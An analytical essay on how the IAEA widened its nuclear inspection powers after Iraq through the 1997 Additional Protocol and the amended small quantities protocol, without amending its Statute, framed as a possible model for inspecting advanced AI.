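# The IAEA Additional Protocol: wider inspection powers without treaty amendment, and whether AI inspection could follow the same route

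## How did nuclear inspection work before 1991, and what did it miss in Iraq?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection. An additional protocol is a treaty that a state can conclude with the IAEA to supplement its ordinary safeguards agreement, giving inspectors more information and wider access. The Agency's Board of Governors approved the standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each state chooses whether to accept it, and the Agency's founding treaty did not change.

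The Additional Protocol grew out of a failure in Iraq. The IAEA had inspected the country's declared nuclear sites for years, but inspectors discovered its large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments that want inspectors to check the most advanced AI could write a new treaty, or they could follow this example and try to add an optional layer to an existing organisation.

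### The legal basis of an inspection

Joining the IAEA does not by itself subject a country to inspection. Article XII of the Agency's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, but only for the Agency's own projects and for arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards. Article III likewise lets the Agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state requests it.

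Most states request IAEA safeguards by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. A country that joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, agrees to accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is mainly natural uranium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

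The NPT leaves the details to a separate treaty between each state and the Agency, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a model from the early 1970s known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Robert Kelley explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that under an older type of agreement, INFCIRC/66, a state put only part of its material and plants under safeguards. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

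Member governments direct the Agency through two bodies. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, meets once a year and approves the budget. The 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing and decides most questions by simple majority. Its members are the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and others that the Conference elects by region. A Director General heads the staff, including the inspectors. If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, the Director General passes their report to the Board, which must call on the state to correct the breach and must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material it has supplied, and suspend the state's privileges as a member.

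### Counting and measuring

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first sends the Agency an initial report listing all its nuclear material, along with design information on its plants. Inspectors check that report through ad hoc inspections. The state and the Agency then negotiate an attachment for each plant, which fixes the points where inspectors may measure material, and routine inspections begin. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports to the Agency. They count fuel elements, weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for a laboratory, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

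All this feeds a simple sum:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + X - Y) - E$$

$B$ is the stock at the start of a period, $X$ is the material added, $Y$ is the material removed, and $E$ is the stock physically counted at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". At a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable pieces, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas it almost never is, because weighing and sampling are inexact and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether MUF is larger than these causes can explain, and whether it approaches the amount needed for a bomb.

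The Agency uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much nuclear material is enough for a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the official definition as the approximate amount of material for which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent of that isotope), and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs much more processing. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb could work with less. The Agency also sets a detection time, which is how long a diversion may go unnoticed and helps determine how often inspectors visit.

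This kind of bookkeeping is good at detecting the removal of material from a declared stock, but it cannot detect a stock that the state never declared. Undeclared uranium adds nothing to $B$, $X$, $Y$ or $E$, so the sum comes out near zero however much of it there is.

### Beyond the agreed points

Routine inspectors had no right to look in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Some work that matters for a bomb also fell outside the reporting rules. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that plants producing uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, did not have to appear in a state's initial report, because full reporting and inspection began only at a later stage of processing. States also did not have to list workshops that made centrifuges or shaped high explosives, because such workshops need not hold nuclear material. Under the standard arrangements of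 the time, a state did not have to submit the design of a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there.

The agreements did allow special inspections, which could go beyond these limits. Article 73 of North Korea's agreement, which has the standard wording, lets the Agency carry one out if it considers that information from the state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The article expressly covers places that routine inspectors can't visit. Article 77 requires the two sides to consult first, and the Agency obtains the extra access in agreement with the state. If the state refuses, the Board can decide under Article 18 that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. All three articles appear in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

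Until 1993 the Agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site, as Hans Blix, then Director General, confirmed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA 1993). This was partly because requesting a special inspection comes close to publicly accusing a government. Kelley describes how the Agency has preferred informal "transparency visits", which both sides can present as voluntary. He says the Agency forfeited the right to special inspections by not using it for some fifty years, with minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. That overstates the legal position, since the Board upheld the right in 1993, but it is a fair description of the Agency's practice.

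The Agency also had no satellites or intelligence service to tell it where to carry out a special inspection, and the governments on its Board were not keen on such inspections. In September 1991, with Iraq's programme already exposed, Iraq's representative complained that other governors had just rejected a draft resolution on South Africa because it mentioned special inspections. He had every reason to embarrass them, but he made the claim in front of them, in a debate whose record the Agency issued as *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

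### Iraq

Iraq concluded its comprehensive agreement in the early 1970s. Its declared programme was small, with three facilities under inspection, and was centred on the Tuwaitha research complex outside Baghdad. Inspectors visited the complex regularly during the 1980s and reported no diversion.

Suspicions existed elsewhere. According to Kelley, the United States had extensive intelligence on an Iraqi weapons programme, and a large fraction of it was available in open publications and newspapers. The European press often discussed Iraq's work on gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. In January 1991, on the third night of the bombing campaign, aircraft struck a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that turned out to be a major producer of yellowcake. Washington had known about it and the Agency had not. (Kelley counts Al Qaim among Iraq's breaches. But on the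 reading that the Agency applied in South Africa a year later, a yellowcake plant did not have to appear in a state's reports, so Al Qaim may be better evidence of how narrow the rules were.)

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state without that state's consent. The resolution directed the Agency to inspect whatever nuclear capabilities Iraq declared and any other location that a new UN Special Commission designated. The Agency was also to plan the destruction or removal of anything usable for a weapon, and to monitor Iraq afterwards. According to Kelley, inspectors could in practice go anywhere at any time and speak to anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality or equipment. These powers came from the resolution, not from Iraq's safeguards agreement. The Agency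 ran the work through an Action Team that sat outside its normal structure and answered to the Director General and the Security Council.

Iraq first said, on 18 April, that it had nothing to declare. After a query from the Action Team's leader, it sent a list of materials and facilities on 27 April. The Agency's chronology for its General Conference, also titled *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), describes the inspections that followed. The first, in May, mostly checked that list at Tuwaitha but included a short-notice visit to Tarmiya, which the Special Commission had chosen. On the second, from 22 June to 4 July, the team visited six sites at short notice. At Abu Ghraib and Falluja, Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in and took material away, despite the chief inspector's order that nothing be moved. The inspectors had photographs of it. They concluded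 that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, in which machines called calutrons send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the rest.

Blix and two senior UN officials had meanwhile gone to Baghdad to demand access to the material the inspectors had seen on 28 June. They judged Iraq's answer inadequate. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to a substantial secret programme that had explored four methods of enrichment and put most of its effort into the calutrons.

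The Board found on 18 July that Iraq had not complied with its safeguards agreement. It condemned Iraq and reported the matter to the Security Council. Australia's governor later called this the first such case in the history of the NPT. In the September debate, France's governor listed what Iraq had hidden: about 100 tons of natural uranium as uranium dioxide, two and a half tons as uranium tetrachloride, and roughly 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride with an average enrichment of 4 per cent. The uranium dioxide alone contained about ten significant quantities of natural uranium, as the Agency defines them.

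A smaller discovery in August was in one way more awkward for the Agency, because it involved a reactor that inspectors visited. Iraq had secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in this safeguarded research reactor, and extracted three grams of plutonium. Iraq dismissed the amount as insignificant, and Germany's governor replied that the Agency might well have exempted it if Iraq had reported it. Three grams is about 1/2,700 of a significant quantity, so a system designed to detect missing kilograms had little chance of catching it through the accounts.

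The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707*, of 15 August 1991, condemned Iraq's breaches of the ceasefire terms and of its safeguards agreement. It ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

In September, inspectors found documentary proof of the weapon work when they raided two office buildings in Baghdad on successive days. Kelley reports that about 90 per cent of the raiding team were American and that US intelligence had identified the buildings. At the first building, the Iraqis refused to let the team keep the papers it had seized. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the papers they had taken, and the two sides faced each other in a car park for several days until Iraq let the team leave. By then, inspectors had smuggled out two progress reports in Arabic that explicitly described the nuclear weapon programme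 and guided the inspectors' work for years.

As the raids show, these inspections were very different from ordinary safeguards. The Agency had no centrifuge specialists on its staff and very little knowledge of weapon design, so it relied on member states for both. Kelley roughly estimates that the inspections took 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, plus a large UN support operation.

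Members of the IAEA's Board of Governors drew different lessons from Iraq in September 1991. Australia's governor thought the Agency had shown that it could deal with undeclared activity if it had the right tools. Canada's governor argued that the ideas behind INFCIRC/153 were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately evaded its commitments. He added that the Security Council had agreed on such strong measures essentially because Iraq was the aggressor in a war it had lost, and that the world might be less united when the next violation occurred. His warning has held up better than his defence of INFCIRC/153, because although Iraq did break its agreement, the agreement had given inspectors no regular means of detecting that.

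### South Africa and the question of completeness

Inspectors call a state's declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Before Iraq, they concentrated on correctness. In an interview from PNNL, a US government laboratory that trains inspectors, a former inspector recalls that discussion inside the Agency shifted after Iraq and North Korea because correctness was no longer good enough.

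South Africa gave the IAEA a chance to test, with a willing government, whether it could verify that a country had declared all its nuclear material. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and its initial report in October listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium that no outsider had been able to verify. It had broken no agreement by producing the uranium, because until then it had accepted safeguards only on particular facilities. The IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the declared inventory was complete.

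The Agency's team began with the two enrichment plants. Uranium-235 does not vanish in enrichment, so over a plant's lifetime the books should balance:

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

$F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of uranium fed in, taken out as enriched product and discarded as depleted waste, and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. If the right-hand side is smaller than the left, some product may be missing. According to the IAEA, both plants showed an apparent discrepancy. The managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had never properly measured the depleted uranium, which was worth little, and this probably caused the discrepancy. For example, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of waste comes to 20 kilograms of uranium-235, not far short of a significant quantity.

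So the team looked for other evidence. It compared the declared output with operating logs and with the pilot plant's electricity consumption, since enrichment uses a lot of power. South Africa still had records going back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require a state to keep them for only five years. The team also visited every place it asked to see, including a military target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. There it saw a metal building, which its hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. In September 1992 the Agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete or that anyone had used Vastrap to test nuclear explosives.

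On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that South Africa had completed six devices and made the uranium core of a seventh. It had melted the material down and returned it to the atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect. In the 1970s it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests. The government finished shredding most of the programme's classified documents the day before the announcement.

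The 1992 findings held up better than one might expect. No test had taken place at Vastrap, and the weapon uranium was already in the declared inventory. The team, now with weapons experts, rechecked thousands of operating records and narrowed the gap in the pilot plant's material balance. It found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made. This cautious conclusion was the best available, even with a government that gave inspectors far more access than the law required. The Agency had also spent more than a year examining the country's nuclear past without establishing that there had been a bomb programme, which South Africa had no obligation to disclose.

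### North Korea refuses

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985, which obliged it to bring a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months. It did so in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Its initial report listed a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it all came from a single operation in 1990.

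Laboratory analysis contradicted this. Plutonium and the waste from its extraction should have matching isotopic signatures, but these did not. Blix told the Security Council that they were like two odd gloves, so there should be two more somewhere. The samples indicated several extraction campaigns and undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

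The waste offered a way to find out because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram produced about 200 cubic metres of waste. US satellite pictures showed two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. One lay under fresh earth and newly planted trees. The other was a building that two Agency officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single storey containing some military equipment, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that was no longer visible.

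The Agency first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, Blix formally requested access to both sites on 9 February 1993 under Article 73. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected to the Agency's reliance on third-party information. On 25 February the Board, which had seen the satellite pictures in closed session, declared without a vote that access was essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, as the IAEA informed its members.

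The legal procedures had worked as their drafters intended, but the inspectors still had no access. On 11 May the Security Council voted by 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal. Their October 1994 agreement promised North Korea two power reactors in return for freezing its existing programme. It also postponed full compliance with the safeguards agreement until much of the reactor project was finished. Fischer took this to mean that inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the waste stores. He thought this acceptable if the agreement really had ended a weapons programme, but he noted that North Korea had successfully resisted every special inspection.

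### What the rules forbade and what the Agency left undone

Legal limits explain some of what inspectors missed before 1991. Routine inspectors had to stay at agreed points, and no agreement let them force their way in. Iraq's legal duties also did not cover everything that later caused alarm. Iraq plainly had to declare its calutrons, because they processed uranium, but its duty to declare its centrifuge workshops was less clear. When France's governor complained that Iraq had concealed the workshops, he cited resolution 687. His case would have been weaker under the safeguards agreement alone, unless nuclear material was present.

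Much of the rest was a matter of practice. From the start, the Agency had the right under the standard text to request a special inspection at an undeclared place. It used that right against North Korea in 1993, drawing on another government's satellite pictures, and the Board backed it over North Korea's objection. Articles 73 and 77 did not stop the Agency from acting on outside information in the 1980s, or from asking Iraq about reports in the European press, but it was not in the habit of asking. The member governments share the blame, since they held the intelligence and sat on the Board.

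A bolder Agency might have caught part of Iraq's programme. The centrifuge work was an open secret, but inspectors established the scale of the calutron effort only in the summer of 1991, with powers that no safeguards agreement confers. If the Agency had asked to visit a particular site in 1989, Iraq could have refused, as North Korea did. A refusal would have been some evidence, since Fischer observes that North Korea's deepened suspicion of its programme. But even to make the request, the Agency needed a specific place, grounds for doubting the state's information, and a Board prepared for a crisis. The agreements gave inspectors no routine, low-key way to visit an undeclared place before matters reached that point.

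## How did the IAEA gain new powers without amending a treaty?

An international organisation can lawfully inspect a country only if its founding treaty allows that kind of work (competence) and the country has agreed to the inspection (consent). After Iraq, the IAEA had the competence it needed but not enough consent. Between 1992 and 1997 its staff worked out how much states had already agreed to, and its member governments negotiated a new text to cover the rest.

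### Competence and consent

The Additional Protocol fitted easily within the IAEA's Statute, which was then forty years old. Article III.A.5, which appears in full in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), allows the Agency to apply safeguards, at a state's request, to "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy". That covers much more than nuclear material at declared sites. It includes uranium mines, and workshops that make centrifuge parts even if no uranium ever enters them. The same phrase limits the Agency to atomic energy, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants it to inspect AI. Once a state has asked for safeguards, Article XII allows, on paper, wider access than any state accepted in 1997.

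The Agency's standard safeguards texts bind a state only once it has consented through a safeguards agreement. Under the Agency's 1965 safeguards rules, included in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a provision of the rules becomes binding only when a safeguards agreement enters into force, and only to the extent that the agreement incorporates it.

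The Agency applied this principle even to definitions. Article XX of the Statute lets the Board of Governors add new substances to the list of nuclear materials. But under paragraph 112 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, an addition made after a state's agreement is in force applies to that state only if the state accepts it.

The NPT obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it does not mention any later supplement. To gain powers beyond those in the existing agreements, the Agency had to ask each government separately, as it had done for the comprehensive agreements themselves. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, describe how a committee open to all the Agency's members drafted INFCIRC/153, the model for those agreements, between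 June 1970 and March 1971. The Board approved the model that April, and each state then concluded its own agreement. The Additional Protocol came about in the same way.

### What an amendment would have required

Any member may propose an amendment to the Statute. Under Article XVIII, the General Conference must approve it by two-thirds of those present and voting, after considering the Board's observations. Two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The amendment then binds every member, including those that voted against it, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave the Agency.

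Members have amended the Statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, each time changing the make-up of the Board. In 1999 the General Conference adopted two more amendments, but neither is in force. One would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, and the other would let the Agency budget for two years at a time instead of one.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists 70 acceptances of the Board amendment as of 30 April 2026. The Agency has about 180 members, so the amendment needs about 120 acceptances. Forty-one members had accepted it by the end of 2004, and only 29 have done so since. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list. Seven acceptances came between July 2023 and April 2026, and at that pace the rest would take about twenty more years.

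The amendment on Board seats may be a poor guide to how one on inspection would have fared, because seats are a contentious subject. The IAEA's record of the 1997 General Conference shows that delegates had already failed to settle the question in 1996. The budget amendment is a better guide because it threatens hardly anyone, and it has stalled too. Many governments probably never got round to accepting it.

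Amending the NPT would have been harder still. Under Article VIII, a majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect. Even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it, so each state would still have decided for itself whether to accept wider inspections. The parties have never amended the treaty.

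Amending the Statute would also have been poorly suited to the task. The Agency's competence was already wide enough, and even if an amendment had widened it, the safeguards agreements would still have confined routine inspectors to agreed points. Members could in theory have amended the Statute to require each other to admit inspectors. But that would have given the governments with most to hide a reason to leave, and it would not have bound NPT parties that had safeguards agreements but did not belong to the Agency.

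### The Board uses what it has

The quickest reform was to use rights that states had already granted. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the Agency could carry out special inspections and obtain access to additional information and locations. It added that it expected special inspections to be rare, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). That November, the British government told Parliament that the right extended to places a state had not declared (Hansard, 1992).

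The Board had committed itself to the principle before any particular country was accused, though it created no new right. When the Agency demanded access to North Korea's suspected waste stores a year later, governors could hardly object that special inspections were limited to declared sites.

At the same session the Board changed the rules on design information, asking states to do something new. Paragraph 42 of the standard agreement requires a state to supply the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material goes in, but leaves the exact deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annexes that the Agency and the state negotiate separately. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that under the old 180-day deadline, a government could build almost an entire enrichment plant without telling the Agency and still be in compliance.

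Under the new schedule, a state would tell the Agency about its programme for a new plant and share the designs as they developed. It would submit a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began, and another on the plant as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Paragraph 39 allows the Agency and a state to change their Subsidiary Arrangements without amending the agreement, so governments did not need to renegotiate a treaty, but they still had to agree to the change. The Agency began consulting them one by one.

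Trade was harder to cover. Iraq had bought a lot of specially designed nuclear equipment abroad, and under INFCIRC/153 states reported transfers of nuclear material but not of equipment. The Agency's staff, the Secretariat, proposed that states report their exports, imports and production, and that inspectors verify the reports. The Board discussed the idea in February and again in June 1992, then sent it back for revision. In the meantime, states could report voluntarily, and in 1993 the Board agreed on a list of items for them to report. Voluntary reporting needed no legal authority, but a country equipping a secret plant could stay out, although its suppliers' reports might still reveal the plant.

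### Programme 93+2 and the line between old and new authority

In June 1992 the Secretariat held a three-day brainstorming session on how to cut costs and find undeclared plants. Afterwards the Director General asked a standing group of outside advisers for urgent help. Their recommendations went into Programme 93+2, which the Secretariat presented in December 1993 and named for the year it began and the two years it was meant to take. Staff were to examine the technical, financial and legal aspects of every proposed measure and report early in 1995.

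IAEA staff sent the Board an overview that March. After extensive comments, they returned in June with a two-part list, described in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Part 1 held measures that the Secretariat believed the Agency could carry out under its existing agreements, and Part 2 held those that needed further legal authority. The Board "noted" the plan to go ahead with Part 1, on the understanding that staff would clear up members' concerns and work out the arrangements with them. Noting the plan was weaker than approving it, and spared governors from endorsing the legal analysis line by line.

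Environmental sampling shows how fine the line was between the Agency's existing powers and new ones. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the swabs to a laboratory, where traces of nuclear material can reveal what people have been doing in a building. Paragraph 74 of the standard agreement already allowed inspectors to use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The Agency could therefore take swabs wherever its inspectors were already entitled to be, and sampling at those places went into Part 1. By the end of June 1997 it had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states, and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states.

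Taking a swab in the building next door was a Part 2 measure, even though the technique and laboratory were the same, because paragraph 76 limited routine inspectors to the agreed points.

The Agency could also make more use of unannounced inspections, because paragraph 84 had always allowed some routine inspections without notice. In the mid-1990s it ran field trials of surprise visits to the usual places at fuel plants in the United States and Sweden and at research reactors in Canada and South Africa. It also began to collect information from open sources more systematically, which required no one's consent, and set up a committee of senior staff to review what it knew about each state.

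Paragraph 8 requires a state to tell the Agency about its safeguarded material and the features of its plants that matter for safeguarding it, and the Agency may ask for only the minimum it needs. States therefore did not have to report work that involves no nuclear material. This gap mattered because, as Rosenthal and colleagues explain, engineers who want to enrich uranium in centrifuges normally spend a long time making rotors and testing them mechanically before they introduce any uranium. The best early evidence of a secret programme is therefore in workshops that states did not have to mention.

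The obstacle was even clearer for uranium mines, because paragraph 33 excludes material in mining and ore processing from safeguards. Lawyers might read a phrase like "other objective methods" broadly, but no reading of the old agreements could turn an express exclusion into a duty to report. Part 2 measures of this kind therefore required each state to sign a new agreement.

### Did the old agreements already cover undeclared material?

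The Agency justified much of Part 1 by arguing that comprehensive agreements had always entitled it to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Daniel Joyner, a professor of international law, has disputed this, mainly in connection with Iran. He argues that a comprehensive agreement lets the Agency verify that a state has not diverted the material it declared, and that the Agency has a general mandate to look for undeclared material only where the state has accepted an additional protocol.

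Several provisions of INFCIRC/153 support him. Paragraph 2 provides for safeguards "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement" and for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that material is not diverted to weapons. The detailed terms, in Part II, describe an audit. Paragraph 30 defines the technical result of the Agency's work as a figure for material unaccounted for in each accounting area, and paragraph 76 restricts where inspectors may go on routine inspections. A reader who started with Part II would probably conclude that the drafters were thinking of declared material. It is also fair to ask why the Agency spent four years preparing a protocol if it already had the power to check that declarations were complete.

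The case for the Agency begins with the word "all". In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in its peaceful activities, and paragraph 2 gives the Agency both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of it. Neither paragraph contains the word "declared". If the mandate covered only declared material, a government could shrink it by leaving material out of its declaration.

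Paragraph 19 is harder still to reconcile with Joyner's reading. It lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when the Agency cannot verify that no material "required to be safeguarded under the Agreement" has been diverted. That wording covers material a state should have declared but hid, as well as material already under safeguards. The provisions on special inspections also count against his reading, because they extend beyond declared sites.

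Governments have also behaved as though the Agency's reading were correct. The General Conference asked for a check on completeness in South Africa, and the Board pursued North Korea over undeclared plutonium. Under the general law of treaties, the parties' later practice is evidence of what a treaty means. But each safeguards agreement is a separate treaty between the Agency and one state or group of states, so a decision by the 35-member Board does not prove that a state not on the Board agreed with it.

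Rosenthal and colleagues convincingly explain why the Agency needed a protocol at all. They think the basic undertakings always covered completeness, but the procedures in Part II gave inspectors few ways to pursue it, and the Agency's own habits narrowed these further. On that view, the protocol supplied tools for an existing duty.

The text supports the Agency on what it may verify, but Joyner's argument is stronger on how it may do so. Without a protocol, the Agency's only compulsory route to an undeclared site is a special inspection, which is a dramatic step. A tribunal is unlikely to settle the matter. Paragraph 22 allows arbitration of most disputes about an agreement, but it excludes disputes over a Board finding under paragraph 19, which a state accused of hiding material would most want to challenge.

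### Committee 24

For Part 2, the Secretariat circulated discussion drafts in December 1995 and February 1996 and a formal draft protocol in June. Summing up governors' concerns, the Board's chairman said that the Agency needed information and access, but that states had legitimate interests to protect and constitutions to respect, and wanted strict confidentiality. On 14 June the Board set up a committee, open to every member, to turn the draft into a model that governments could accept. It was known as Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth committee the Board had created.

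Representatives of 61 states and two intergovernmental organisations attended each of the first three sessions. They went through the draft article by article in July, submitted written amendments over the summer, and worked through those in October. The chairman then issued a "rolling text" that showed where delegates agreed and gave alternative wordings where they did not. Delegates had reached consensus on most of the language by the end of January 1997, and the committee approved a final draft on 4 April. Peterson (1997), in *Strengthened IAEA Safeguards System Approved*, reported the result from the US mission to the Agency and expected the Board to agree without much more trouble. The four sessions together spanned only 29 days, a speed that Rosenthal and colleagues attribute to the five years of review that came before.

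They describe a basic division between governments that wanted to spare their nuclear industries cost and disruption and governments that wanted a stronger Agency, though some wanted both. Delegates argued over how much notice inspectors should give, how far they could go during a visit, how to protect commercial secrets, and what manufacturers and exporters would have to report.

The final reporting rules favoured industry. The Secretariat's 1992 proposals covered both exports and imports and included verification. Under the final text, a state reports exports of listed equipment and confirms imports only if the Agency asks, and the Agency does not systematically check either. The export list repeats the items that the Board adopted for voluntary reporting in 1993. The list of manufacturing activities concentrates on enrichment, and a state need only describe the scale of the work at each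 location. Delegates left dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, off both lists, although a secret programme may need many of them.

Constitutional objections led to softer wording on access, because a government may have no legal power to force its way into private premises for foreign inspectors. For some locations, therefore, a state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency in another way. To protect secrets, the committee gave states the right to ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that shield sensitive things at a site while inspectors work. When the Secretariat sent the Board its rules on confidential information in March 1997, the Board generally endorsed them but asked for improvements, and there was wide support for bringing in a group of experts.

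Equal treatment was also an issue. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, so a protocol written only for other states would have put new burdens on German or Japanese companies, for example, but not on their American competitors. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board could not have approved the model protocol unless the nuclear-weapon states had shown that they would accept some of it. The United States offered to accept every measure, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states.

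The Board set out different rules for different groups of states in a foreword to the text. A nuclear-weapon state chooses the measures it thinks will help. States such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular items, may negotiate whichever measures they are prepared to accept. But a protocol with a state that has a comprehensive agreement must contain "all of the measures" in the model. The Board can enforce this because it must approve each protocol before the Agency can conclude it.

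A country with a comprehensive agreement must accept the protocol whole because the Agency wants to be able to conclude that nothing there is undeclared. If governments could strike out clauses, those with secrets would remove the ones that might expose them, and the Agency's conclusion would no longer mean the same thing for every country. Nuclear-weapon states can choose among the clauses because they may lawfully keep military material that inspectors never see, so the Agency does not seek that conclusion about them. The drawback of requiring the whole protocol is that a government with a serious objection to one clause has to refuse all of it, though it can still invite inspectors in informally.

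The Board met in special session on 15 May 1997. It noted statements from states without comprehensive agreements, endorsed the committee's understandings on how the protocol would fit with existing agreements, and approved the model protocol. The Director General then wrote to every state that had a safeguards agreement and invited it to conclude its own protocol, without which nothing would change for that state.

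The drafters let the Board update parts of the protocol without seeking each state's consent again. The Board may amend the lists of manufacturing activities and export items on the advice of a working group that any member can join, and its changes take effect four months later. A state that brings the protocol into force therefore agrees in advance to updates it has not seen. By contrast, both INFCIRC/153 and the protocol still require the state to accept each change to the definition of nuclear material. Governments were evidently willing to let the Board change the lists, but not the definition on which everything else depends.

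### The small quantities protocol

The Agency used the same method again in 2005, this time to take back a concession. Since 1974, the many countries with little or no nuclear material and no nuclear plants had been able to add a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement, suspending most of the agreement's detailed procedures. These countries did not have to submit an initial report on their material, and the Agency could not carry out ordinary inspections there. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the Agency therefore could not check whether a country qualified for the exemption. It had to assume the country did unless it heard otherwise.

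The limits were also generous. A qualifying state could hold up to one kilogram of plutonium, or its equivalent in other special fissionable material, and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. The state could therefore keep one significant quantity of natural uranium without reporting it.

On 20 September 2005 the Board decided that the 1974 text was a weakness in the safeguards system. It approved a new version, which appears in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). Under the new version, a state that has decided to build a nuclear plant no longer qualifies, and states that still qualify must submit an initial report and allow inspections. The Board also decided to approve only the new version from then on.

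The Board could do this for future protocols on its own authority, but it could not rewrite existing ones. According to the IAEA's announcement of the decision, 76 states had the old protocol in force at the time and another 12 had signed one. The Agency had to ask each government in writing to accept the new terms. The change takes effect when the Agency receives a signed paper letter in reply, usually from a head of state or foreign minister. The Agency sent the first requests in December 2005, and Palau became the first country to amend its protocol, on 15 March 2006.

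Although this is about the easiest kind of treaty-making, it has been slow. The IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists 87 states that the Agency had asked or expected to ask for a change. By May 2023, 61 of them had amended their protocols and 11 others had given theirs up. The Agency wrote to 28 states that still had the old text in September 2020, and eight of them had amended it by May 2023.

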